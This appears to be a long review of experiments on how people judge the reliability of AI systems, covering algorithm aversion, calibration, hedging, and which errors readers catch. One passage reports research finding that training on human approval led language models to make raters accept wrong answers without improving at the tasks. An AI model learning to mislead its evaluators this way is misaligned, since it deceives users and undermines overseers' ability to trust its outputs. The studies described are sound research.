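The model was more accurate than people in all five of the paper's studies, so it was the better bet. Yet people who had seen it perform were less likely to bet on it, even if they had also seen it outperform a person. In the admissions study, 180 people had seen the model's results and 181 had not. With groups of that size, a gap must be at least about 10 percentage points to be statistically significant, so the effect was not small.

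Participants might have had too much faith in their own predictions. To check, Dietvorst and colleagues had another 354 people choose between the model's predictions and those of a different participant. Seeing the model perform also made these people less likely to choose it.

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. This may be partly because they expected too much of the machine. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), a study of automated decision aids, describes a "perfect automation" schema, in which people expect a machine to perform flawlessly. Nobody can predict class rankings exactly, so anyone who watched the model saw it make errors. Someone who expected perfection is right to lower her opinion of a model that is merely good, but not so far that she prefers a worse forecaster.

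Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found a related imbalance among people who used a fault-diagnosis aid to supervise a technical system. The aid's failures affected their trust in it more than its correct advice did.

By contrast, *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021), a Journal of Marketing press release about research on marketing failures, reports that consumers forgive algorithms more readily than they forgive people. Both findings can be true, because forgiving a company for its algorithm's mistake is different from betting money on the algorithm's next prediction.

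### Failing at something easy

In *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust*, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) tested whether it matters how easy the failed task was, which Dietvorst and colleagues did not test. Participants looked for targets with the help of an automated aid. In one experiment, the aid missed targets either on easy trials or on hard ones. In another, it made mistakes either on hard trials alone or on both kinds, and the researchers also varied whether the mistakes were misses or false alarms.

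In both experiments, people whose aid had failed on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the hard trials than people whose aid had failed only on hard ones. They also shifted their own threshold for reporting a target and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

The ability model predicts this pattern, since a failure on an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than a failure on a hard one. But people may also notice errors on easy tasks more. *Learning From the Slips of Others* (2018), a study of brain activity and trust in machines, argues that a mistake stands out when the observer could easily have done the task. An aid that fails on easy trials would then look worse even to someone who infers nothing about its ability.

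Difficulty also affects how much people need an aid. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) explains that people may rely on an aid for a hard task because they doubt themselves, sometimes when they would do better alone. The aid may also make more visible errors on a hard task, which discourages people from using it. How often someone accepts an aid's advice is therefore an imperfect measure of how reliable she thinks it is.

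### Predicting ChatGPT's mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux avoided both complications by telling participants whether the answers were right and asking them for a percentage chance of success, instead of observing whether they took advice. The 414 multiple-choice problems came from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics, and covered fourth grade through the end of high school. An average of about 41 adults attempted each problem, and difficulty for humans ranged from 0 to 92%.

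The AI was the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. It got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for people, and its failure rate was about a fifth however hard the problems were for people. Knowing how many people failed a problem therefore barely helped predict whether ChatGPT would fail it.

One group of 222 participants estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person had solved a problem, and a separate group of 911 estimated the chance that ChatGPT had. Each participant judged ten problems after trying to solve them, and could earn 10 cents per estimate for accuracy. The instructions did not mention difficulty, and neither group knew about the other.

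For every 10-point rise in a problem's difficulty for humans, participants' confidence in a person fell by about 6.5 points and their confidence in ChatGPT by 3.2. They gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of success on the easiest problems, which was roughly 10 points too high, and about 65% on the hardest, which was roughly 15 points too low. But their average estimate was 80%, within two points of the truth, so a survey that asked only how often ChatGPT gets school mathematics right would not have revealed these errors.

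Confidence fell half as steeply with difficulty for ChatGPT as for people, perhaps because participants only partly projected human difficulty onto it. Dreyfuss and Raux propose another explanation, that people think machines are better at mathematics across the board. Among the most optimistic tenth of participants judging a person, confidence fell by 3.5 points for every 10 points of difficulty, nearly the same as for ChatGPT. This comparison isn't decisive, because anyone who gives high estimates throughout has little room to vary them, and 43% of the estimates for ChatGPT were exactly 100%.

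Dreyfuss and Raux then tested what people learn from a single result. Participants estimated the chance of success on a hard problem, saw how ChatGPT or a person had done on a second problem, and revised their estimate. The second problem came from either the easiest or the hardest tenth of problems. Multiplying the paper's regression slopes by the gap in difficulty gives the size of the effect.

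| Comparison | Judging a person | Judging ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Extra rise in confidence after a success, if the problem was hard instead of easy | 16 points | 13 points |
| Extra fall in confidence after a failure, if the problem was easy instead of hard | 11 points | 5 points |

People held failing an easy task against ChatGPT more than failing a hard one, but only by about 5 points, with a margin of error from about 1 to 9. There is no sign that they judged a machine more harshly than a person for a silly mistake. Impressive successes misled them more than silly mistakes did.

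The design may understate the effect of failures. Participants made predictions only about hard problems, because their confidence on easy ones was already close to 100%. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may also reason directly from one problem to similar ones, in which case a failure on an easy problem would have lowered expectations more for another easy problem than for a hard one. However, more participants failed the comprehension check after seeing ChatGPT get something wrong, and the researchers replaced them. If some of these people had trouble believing that ChatGPT had failed, the results for failures leave out those most resistant to the evidence.

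In another respect, the design may overstate projection, because participants had just tried each problem and knew how hard it felt. Someone who pastes a problem into a chatbot without reading it closely has a weaker sense of its difficulty to project onto the AI.

### Sixty rounds with "Morgan" or a black box

Because a single result is little evidence, Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a longer study, with 117 people and 60 problems. Half were grade-school problems with a blue border, and half were high-school problems with a green border. People solve 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants assigned each problem to the AI or to a random person and learned whether their choice had succeeded, but not how the other would have done. At the end, they decided who should handle ten more problems of each colour.

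The best choice was to use the AI only for the green problems. The stated success rates give the expected cost of the alternatives:

| Final choice | Blue problems right, of 10 | Green problems right, of 10 | Total, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for green only | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |
| AI for everything | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| People for everything | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| AI for blue only | 6.6 | 2.3 | 8.9 |

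Over-adoption therefore reduced participants' scores by 1.2 correct answers out of 20, whereas refusing to use the AI at all would have reduced them by 4.3. If the final bonus of up to $2 was proportional to the number of correct answers, over-adoption cost participants about 12 cents, so they had little reason to worry about it.

The loss would be larger in a job made up mostly of easy tasks. If nine tasks in ten were blue, using the AI for everything would give a success rate of 66%, against 72.5% for people alone and 76.8% for the best division of labour. With these success rates, using the AI for everything becomes worse than not using it at all once blue tasks exceed about 78% of the total.

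The experiment mainly tested whether a human-like presentation makes people project more. One group worked with "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other group worked with a "black box", which the instructions described without any human reference. In the Morgan group, 34% chose the AI for everything, compared with 15% in the black-box group. A smaller share made the best choice with Morgan (55%) than with the black box (73%).

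These percentages come from small groups. About 20 people over-adopted Morgan and 9 over-adopted the black box, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 4 to 35 percentage points. An earlier sample of 309 people also showed less over-adoption with the black box, but participants did not make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux thought that many of them had misjudged which colour was harder for people, so they added the school levels to the instructions and recruited the 117. The improvement in decisions has therefore appeared only in the later sample, after the instructions changed.

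The black-box description also made people less confident in the AI from the start, which could reduce its use without any change in projection. But after Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for initial beliefs, the gap in over-adoption was still about 20 points. They also compared participants' estimates for the two colours. With Morgan, people who thought the AI was good at one kind of problem tended to think it was good at the other, but with the black box this link had disappeared by the end of the 60 rounds, as expected if people were projecting less.

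These results don't show that companies should present every AI system as a black box. The researchers chose success rates that made over-adoption the most likely mistake, so making people warier could only help with that mistake. If an AI beat people at everything, the same wariness might lead them to use it too little. The name, logo, typing effect and wording also all differed between the two groups, so it is unclear which mattered most.

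Even in the Morgan group, a majority of participants settled on using the AI for only one kind of task, and they chose the right kind. This shows a limit to the theory behind the study, because under the model of all-or-nothing adoption, someone who projects fully can never do this. The coloured borders made it easy to keep a separate tally for each type of task, which few people do in ordinary use.

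### From one subject to another

School mathematics is a single field, and in the ability model, people see its tasks as closely related. Vafa and colleagues covered a much wider range, using 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models. The subjects included law, metabolism and tracking which footballer plays where. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw whether it had answered another correctly, and could then change their estimate. The survey did not name a model, so the estimates reflect beliefs about language models in general.

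In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most people did not change their estimate. This is reasonable, since most random pairs are barely related. If a model knows about a sitcom, that is hardly evidence that it can do arithmetic. Even related questions may be uninformative when everyone expected the result, such as a correct answer to a basic question about colour.

Vafa and colleagues collected their data in seven stages so that such pairs would not take up most of the survey. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, then drew most of the next stage's pairs from the top tenth of its predictions. A final stage supplied 492 pairs for testing, each judged by at least eight people. The total of 18,972 judgements consists of 18,480 individual responses and the majority verdicts on those 492 pairs.

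This targeting produced far more examples of people changing their minds, but the dataset can't be used to estimate how often they do so in ordinary use. Given one test pair that changed the majority's belief and one that did not, BERT correctly identified which was which 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method based only on whether the model's answer had been right. The targeting makes BERT's result look somewhat better, because the test pairs came from the top and bottom 1% of its earlier predictions and so should have been easier to tell apart than typical pairs.

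People reacted more to failures than to successes. For random pairs of questions, BERT predicted a 46% chance that someone would revise their belief after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. Difficulty seemed to matter as the ability model implies. In one of the paper's examples, a wrong answer to a basic question about colour was likely to change expectations about a complex chemistry question, but a right answer was not.

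In a small additional study, Vafa and colleagues tested whether these inferences work better for people than for language models. They used chemistry and logic questions and did not tell participants whether a person or a language model had answered. When participants were confident that the next answer would be right, or confident that it would be wrong, their prediction was correct more often if the answer came from a person. This is some of the most direct evidence that people's ordinary way of judging ability works better for people than for language models, though only 15 people supplied the human answers.

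### When wrong answers are costly

The best-known result of the survey is that larger models did worse than smaller ones when mistakes were costly. To obtain it, Vafa and colleagues compared the beliefs with the actual answers of eight models: Alpaca, three sizes of Llama-2, Mistral Instruct, StripedHyena Nous, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For each question, the score was

$$\ell_\alpha = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

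Here $y$ is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if not, $b$ is the person's belief that it would answer correctly, and $\alpha$ is how much more a wrong answer counts than a right one. Confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones both raise the score. Vafa and colleagues averaged the score over 500 random pairs of questions and rescaled it so that 1 is perfect. They simulated the beliefs with BERT because they had not asked people about these pairs.

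If a wrong answer does $\alpha$ times as much harm as a right answer does good, a person should use the model only when her confidence that it will answer correctly is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. For $\alpha = 19$, this threshold is 95%.

| Threshold in the paper | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold that fits the figures | 50% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
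| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

The paper's middle two headings, 90% and 95%, seem to be mistakes for 95% and 98%. The figures fit the formula at 95% and 98% but not at 90% and 95%, and the paper uses the 95% and 98% thresholds when it repeats the analysis with another score. If so, GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models even when a wrong answer counted 19 times as much as a right one. It came last only when a wrong answer counted 99 times as much.

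At that extreme, the ranking depends almost entirely on how confident people are in a model's wrong answers. For a model that is right three-quarters of the time, wrong answers make up 97% of the weight. GPT-4 ranked below Alpaca because the simulated confidence in its wrong answers was a point or two higher. Vafa and colleagues give no margin of error for the scores.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of the accuracy and confidence behind the scores. If GPT-4 got 76.5% of the questions right, and people were 63% confident in every answer whether right or wrong, its scores would be within 0.001 of those in the table. Alpaca's scores fit an accuracy of about 34% and a confidence of 61%. These estimates do not come from the paper. They suggest that people were too confident in Alpaca and not confident enough in GPT-4, because seeing one answer to a random question told them very little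 about which model they were dealing with. Vafa and colleagues instead conclude that larger models can create false confidence.

The score also doesn't measure what would happen if people acted on these beliefs. Someone who requires 99% confidence to use a model but has only 63% would use neither model, so neither could harm her. The score still penalizes GPT-4 for the two extra points of confidence. A more direct test would count right and wrong answers only on questions where people's confidence passed the threshold. The survey is good evidence of how people generalize from one answer to another, but weak evidence that a better model is worse to use in high-stakes work. The theoretical argument that this can happen still holds.

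### From one machine to others

People may also generalize from one AI system to another. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) studied this in 13 preregistered experiments with 3,724 participants, on government services such as allocating benefits and law enforcement. They found that people generalized an algorithm's failure more broadly than a human official's. For instance, if a benefits algorithm makes a mistake in one region, people are more likely to expect mistakes from a different algorithm elsewhere than they are to expect mistakes from another official after an official makes one.

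Longoni and colleagues trace this to the way people see groups they don't belong to. Members of other groups often seem more alike than members of one's own, and AI systems likewise seem more alike than people do. This error differs from projection, in which people treat machines as human, because it comes from treating machines as more uniform than humans. It also differs from a general dislike of algorithms, which would lower expectations even if no algorithm had failed.

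Whether the inference is a mistake depends on how the systems are related. Officials in different offices usually make errors independently, but offices that run the same software may make identical errors, and products with different names can rely on the same language model. A person who hears that a chatbot has invented a legal citation is right to be suspicious of a second chatbot built on the same model, but has less reason to doubt a system that reads X-rays. Showing that people *over*generalize, as the paper's subtitle claims, requires knowing how often one system's failure predicts another's.

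### Paid predictions and everyday use

Paying people for accurate predictions gives them a reason to report what they believe. The sums were small, but Dreyfuss and Raux cite research in which much larger rewards did little to reduce mistakes in how people update their beliefs. A bigger concern is that predicting whether an answer will be right is only part of deciding how to use a system. Someone who thinks a chatbot has a 60% chance of being right may use it to draft an email she will read through, but refuse to use it for a drug dose. Her prediction is the same in both cases, and it doesn't show whether she will check the result.

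The experiments also held constant some conditions that vary in everyday use. Researchers chose questions with a single correct answer so that they could mark them automatically, but users choose their own questions and often ask for things like advice or summaries, which can be partly right and partly wrong. Participants also learned immediately whether an answer was correct, while users may never discover that an answer was wrong and so can't learn from it. Someone who has used a chatbot for months also has much more evidence than a single answer.

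Newer models have replaced all the language models in these experiments, which affects some findings more than others. ChatGPT 3.5 failed a fifth of the school problems at every level of difficulty, but a model that can solve research-level mathematics would probably get nearly all of them right. Using such a model for everything would then be the best choice in the 60-round study, so the people who over-adopted Morgan would not be making a mistake. Researchers would need tasks that current systems fail but people find easy, such as questions about everyday pictures, to test whether people still project human difficulty onto these systems and whether doing so misleads them.

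## Experiments on which errors people catch

In most of the experiments on success and failure, researchers told participants whether the system had been right. Someone using a chatbot usually has to work that out from the answer itself. To measure how well people do this, researchers show them real AI output, some of it wrong, and ask them to judge it.

### Judging an answer by its explanation

A language model's internal probabilities often show signs of doubt when its answer is wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can detect that doubt from the model's text. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that ranges from high-school to professional level. GPT-4o mini gave short answers to trivia questions. Newer models have since replaced all three.

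The researchers measured a model's confidence in a multiple-choice answer as the highest probability it gave to any of the letters A to D. If the highest was 46%, for C, the model's confidence in C was 0.46. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true".

To measure people's confidence, researchers showed 122 participants questions with the model's explanations of its answers and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. Each participant judged 40 questions and never saw the model's probabilities.

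Steyvers and colleagues scored both kinds of confidence for calibration and for discrimination. For calibration, they sorted the ratings into $M$ bands by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of ratings and $B_m$ is the set of ratings in band $m$. Suppose a person rates half of the answers at 90% confidence and the other half at 50%. If 60% of the first half and 50% of the second half are right, their calibration error is 0.15. The discrimination score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

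| Model | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, people | Discrimination, model | Discrimination, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

People did only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities separated the two fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, people were also far too confident.

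The calibration figures depend partly on how the researchers chose the questions. To get a spread of confidence levels, they included many more doubtful answers than a user would normally see. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a larger set of trivia questions right, but only 63% of the ones in the experiment. A participant who knew the 85% figure and gave it as their rating for every answer would have looked 22 points overconfident. This can't explain the results for PaLM 2, which scored about the same on the chosen questions as on the full test. It also barely affects discrimination, because raising every rating by the same amount leaves the discrimination score unchanged.

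In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers after seeing the model's, and they kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, the model's answer was right 39% of the time and their replacement was right 33% of the time, so the changes lowered accuracy overall. The models were right about half the time, which implies that participants rejected about 22% of the wrong answers and 14% of the right ones. These rates are close to those in the earlier hypothetical example of a reader outside her field, whose verdicts depended only slightly on how often the model was wrong.

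The errors may have been harder to see because the researchers told each model which answer it had given and then asked it to explain that answer. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that a model tends to write whatever best supports an answer it has already given. A model that reasons before it answers might show more visible signs of doubt.

### Length, confidence and polish

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues showed 179 people explanations that the models had been prompted to write at different lengths and with different levels of confidence (not sure, somewhat sure or sure). GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and the confidence level, in about nine words.

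Participants gave higher ratings when the model sounded more certain and when it wrote more. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word versions, and the statistical test favoured no difference. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people were reading superficially and treating length as a sign of accuracy. Most of them probably had no better option, since few knew the subjects well enough to follow the reasoning.

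The instruction to sound unsure sometimes changed the content of an explanation as well as its tone. In one question, a moving cart hits a stationary one and sticks to it, and the right answer is that both then have the same velocity. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to be brief and doubtful about this answer, it declared a different option correct. Comparisons between confident and doubtful explanations therefore don't isolate the effect of tone. The nine-word versions avoid this problem because they contain no reasoning.

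People did respond sensibly to hedging, so the researchers used the existing ratings to estimate what would happen if a model hedged only when its own confidence was low. They kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" counted as a match up to 65% confidence, "somewhat sure" from there to 75%, and "sure" above that. In this subset, discrimination rose to 0.69 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini and to 0.65 for PaLM 2, and calibration error fell for all three.

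These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same ratings they used to measure the gains. When they averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, a little over half of the gain remained. No participant used a system whose wording reliably matched its confidence, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would learn to trust such wording or start to ignore it.

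Matched wording also did not improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They were better at telling which answers were doubtful but did not know what to put instead. A user who can look up the answer or ask a colleague would benefit more.

Hedging based on a model's confidence helps users only if the model tends to be more confident when it is right. In *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a study of 1,886 questions on subjects including factual knowledge and the detection of deception, the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so hedging of this kind would have given users almost no help in spotting its errors.

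Assertive wording can also hide errors from people whose job is to mark them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo instructed language models to answer more or less assertively and asked paid raters to mark several kinds of error. Raters missed factual errors that closer checking revealed, and they missed more when the answer was assertive. Developers use such ratings to train models. If raters overlook errors in assertive answers, training will reward assertiveness as well as accuracy, and Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence that it does. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues found that training a model on human approval made people more likely to accept its wrong answers but did not make it better at the tasks.

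Polished writing may sway people's judgments more as they tire or the material gets harder. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) asked evaluators to judge answers from several anonymised language models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted well-written wrong answers as credible. They also confused criteria that the researchers had tried to keep apart, such as correctness, relevance and support from sources.

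Their explanation is plausible, but the study can't separate it from others because the researchers deliberately changed the tasks between rounds and also replaced the rating scales with checklists. Evaluators may have become less careful because the tasks were harder, because the new forms encouraged quicker judgements or because they were tired of checking. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need to vary one at a time, using answers that contain errors of a known kind.

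### Easy questions and hard ones

If people mostly catch errors on questions they find easy, they will see a system's silly mistakes and miss its sophisticated ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues examined this in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (2024). They put thousands of questions to models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and the open-source BLOOM families. The questions covered arithmetic, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information into another form. People then marked the answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant, meaning the model had not really answered.

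Participants judged between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers to be correct, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*. SiliconANGLE's *Study: Even as larger AI models improve, answering more questions leads to more wrong answers* (2024) gives 10% for easy questions and 40% for difficult ones, but this split may be a simplification, since Engadget gives only the range.

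If the split is roughly right, people would catch 90% of the errors on easy questions and 60% of those on hard ones, making them 1.5 times as likely to notice an error on an easy question. A model would then look less reliable on hard questions as long as its true error rate there was more than 1.5 times its rate on easy ones. Most models of that period would have met this condition, since their accuracy fell as questions got harder. Unequal detection would therefore have made hard questions look safer than they were, but probably not safer than easy ones.

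A level of difficulty is safe only if the model is hardly ever wrong or people catch nearly all its errors. On easy questions, people caught more errors, but the models still made some. On hard questions, the models were wrong more often and people were worse at noticing. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher not involved in the study, told Science Media Centre Spain that larger models did better on difficult tasks but became less reliable on simpler ones. Schellaert concluded in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that having users correct the errors is not a solution.

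How safe is safe enough depends on the use. If a model gets 5% of easy questions wrong and people pass a tenth of those errors, they accept 5 wrong answers in every 1,000. That is fine for a pub quiz but not for a pharmacy. If it gets half of the hard questions wrong and people pass 40% of those errors, about 29% of the answers they accept are wrong, even if they never reject a right one. (The model's error rates here are invented.)

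The newer models in the study also answered almost every question, while the older ones often avoided answering. This can make failures harder to notice, because users may mistake a wrong answer for a correct one. If a new model answers 40 hard questions that the old one declined and gets half of them right, its users gain 20 correct answers. If they accept 40% of the wrong answers, they also end up with 8 errors. They are still better off unless a wrong answer does more than 2.5 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

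The pass rates of up to 40% also seem low next to the multiple-choice experiments of Steyvers and colleagues, where participants kept nearly 80% of the wrong answers. Differences between the tasks may explain much of the gap. Zhou and colleagues included tasks where people can check an answer without knowing it in advance. For example, few people can unscramble a long anagram quickly, but almost anyone can confirm that a proposed word uses the right letters. By contrast, rereading an answer about which treaty ended a war does little to help someone who doesn't already know. How hard a task is for people is therefore an imperfect guide to how many errors they will catch. Zhou and colleagues also asked participants only to mark answers as wrong, which takes less knowledge than replacing them, as participants had to do in the Steyvers experiments.

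When an answer does depend on prior knowledge, people often also lack the knowledge that the model lacks. In *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the AI was wrong on 31.1% of the questions. People working alone correctly answered only about 29% of the questions it got wrong (8.9% of all questions). They might still have spotted some of its other errors, for instance because an explanation contradicted itself.

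There is clearer evidence that error rates have changed with later models than that people now catch errors at a different rate. Zhou and colleagues published dozens of examples in which OpenAI's o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models released after their experiments failed in similar ways. They describe these examples as anecdotal, and the models are now out of date too. In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better Than Humans*, o1-mini and GPT-5 made no mistakes on a simple reading task that the earlier chatbots Bard and Gemini had got wrong.

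Progress on easy tasks has been uneven, though. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT-5 mini, tested in 2025, was about as accurate as ChatGPT-3.5 had been a year earlier. On questions with two possible answers, both were 60% better than chance after adjusting for guessing, which means about 80% correct if the adjustment was the usual one. Mesut Cicek, who led the work, warned that such models can explain incorrect answers persuasively. If models become more accurate, people may also check them less.

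### When people's confidence is a good guide

People are sometimes better than this at judging what is likely to be right. For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) wrote 405 questions about the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Specialists read how each experiment worked, predicted the result, and rated from 1 to 5 how feasible it was to predict without running the experiment.

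The specialists got only about 20% of the predictions right, but they had a good idea which ones. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. Because their average was 20%, at most about a fifth of their predictions can have been in the top category, so they could confidently rely on their own reasoning for only a minority of questions.

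The specialists' task differed from judging a chatbot's answer in several ways. They had worked out the predictions themselves, so they knew where they had guessed. They answered questions in their own subfields, and three-quarters of them had doctorates. (Experiments on expertise test how much such knowledge helps people judge AI output.) They also saw no fluent explanation supporting a particular answer. Their ratings show that people can have well-founded confidence, but not that the same people would spot an AI system's false prediction.

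The 15 language models that Sehwag and colleagues tested were also more accurate on the questions that the specialists had rated as feasible and easy. The models' ratings of their own confidence barely predicted their accuracy, which stayed around 20% whether the ratings were high or low. A scientist deciding which of a model's predictions to believe would therefore have done better to ask a colleague how predictable the experiment was than to rely on the model's stated confidence.

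In this setting, assuming that the models struggle with the same questions as humans would have worked fairly well. With the school mathematics problems of Dreyfuss and Raux, that assumption misled people because ChatGPT's failures were unrelated to human difficulty. Even here, the specialists' ratings could only separate questions the models were more likely to get right from those they were less likely to get right. If a model answers only one of two equally predictable questions correctly, the ratings can't show which one. The study tested models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, and the newer models' failures may not match what specialists find hard as closely.

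### Factual errors, bad logic, omissions and invented sources

Errors also differ in what a reader needs to catch them. To notice a false date, she must know the right one or look it up. If a conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, she can in principle see this from the text alone by reading closely. When a summary leaves out an important qualification, nothing on the page looks wrong, so she has to check the original document. An invented source can also look real, but a quick search will often show that it doesn't exist.

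The experiments give much better estimates of the detection rate for some of these errors than for others. The studies by Steyvers and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues measured whether people noticed that a final answer was wrong, but their overall rates combine factual errors with mistakes in reasoning or calculation. Hosking and colleagues come closer to measuring a rate for factual errors, because their raters marked these separately and the researchers compared the marks with a more careful check.

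It may be hard to measure how often people catch each kind of error, because many responses contain more than one kind. Sehwag and colleagues used a language model to classify the errors in wrong responses. On average, 80% of these responses contained factual errors or errors in extracting information, and 87% contained flaws in logic, so at least two-thirds contained both. A reader who rejects such a response may have noticed either one. Only about 10% showed that the model had misunderstood the question, and fewer than 1% had formatting faults. Readers without specialist knowledge have the best chance of noticing these last two kinds of error.

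These studies provide evidence that omissions happen, but not of how often readers notice them. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes research in which chatbots summarised scientific articles and often made the claims broader than they were in the originals. A summary might turn a finding about a particular group of patients into a claim about patients in general. ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, then recent models, did this more than older ones. Asking a chatbot to avoid inaccuracies also seemed to make the problem worse. Someone who reads only the summary may trust a claim more because leaving out the qualification makes it simpler and clearer.

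Whether people catch invented sources also depends mostly on whether anyone checks. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that obvious fabrications are easy to catch, while plausible citations and mostly correct summaries get past users. This fits the experiments, but it is a journalist's account and doesn't say how many errors users missed. Oliveira and colleagues cite a study in which 45% of AI responses had at least one significant problem, and note that journalists have found AI assistants misquoting or inventing sources. A professional who checks every reference will find many errors that an ordinary reader would never suspect.

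People cannot detect some kinds of unreliability by checking a single answer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) tested twelve language models as tools for automating medical assessment, running each three times. Several made no mistakes when they finished the task but failed entirely on another run. A teacher who tried one of these models once, on a good run, could check every line, find no errors and still not know that the model might fail the next time.

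## Experiments on task domain, expertise and experience with AI

In the experiments on catching errors, most people judged answers on subjects they knew little about. People's judgement might also depend on the kind of task, how well they know the subject, or how much they have used AI, and these influences are easy to confuse. A doctor may distrust a chatbot's medical advice because she believes machines are bad at medicine, because she has spotted mistakes that other people would miss, or because she has used chatbots long enough to be wary of them on any subject.

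### Tasks that seem objective or subjective

In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective than for tasks that seem objective. By subjective they mean open to interpretation and dependent on opinion or intuition. *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), their summary for marketers, reports that people consider algorithms better than human experts at analysing data and giving directions, but worse at hiring employees and recommending romantic partners.

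In one experiment, researchers advertised dating advice and financial advice, and varied whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm. For financial advice, the click rates were almost the same, at 1.8% for the person and 1.6% for the algorithm. For dating advice, they were 2.1% for the person and 0.5% for the algorithm. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* describes another study, in which an advertisement for algorithmic dating advice drew more clicks when it claimed that numerical data were the best way to choose whom to date. A click shows curiosity but doesn't show that the person would follow the advice.

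To measure reliance more directly, the researchers asked people to forecast a stock index with an algorithm's help. They told some participants that share prices depend on numerical indicators and told others that prices depend on feelings and intuition. Reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 with the first description and 0.22 with the second. The gap disappeared among participants who had read that algorithms can make art and music and understand emotions (0.36 and 0.40, respectively).

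The comparison also depends on which human the algorithm is up against. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people identical advice and changed only the label, so that some thought it came from an algorithm and others thought it came from people. They then measured how far each person moved towards it:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

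In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received the advice "163 pounds", labeled as coming from either an algorithm or other people. The average weight on advice, which is the fraction of the distance people moved from their first guess toward the advice, was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and moved by these averages would end at 152 pounds with the algorithm label and 149 with the human one.

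Logg and colleagues found the same preference for algorithms when people predicted whether one person would be attracted to another, a highly subjective task. This seems to contradict the results from the dating advertisements, but the human advice in their experiment was the average opinion of 48 ordinary people, whereas an advertisement for a human dating adviser suggests a professional. Logg and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer an algorithm to people like themselves but still prefer a human expert to an algorithm.

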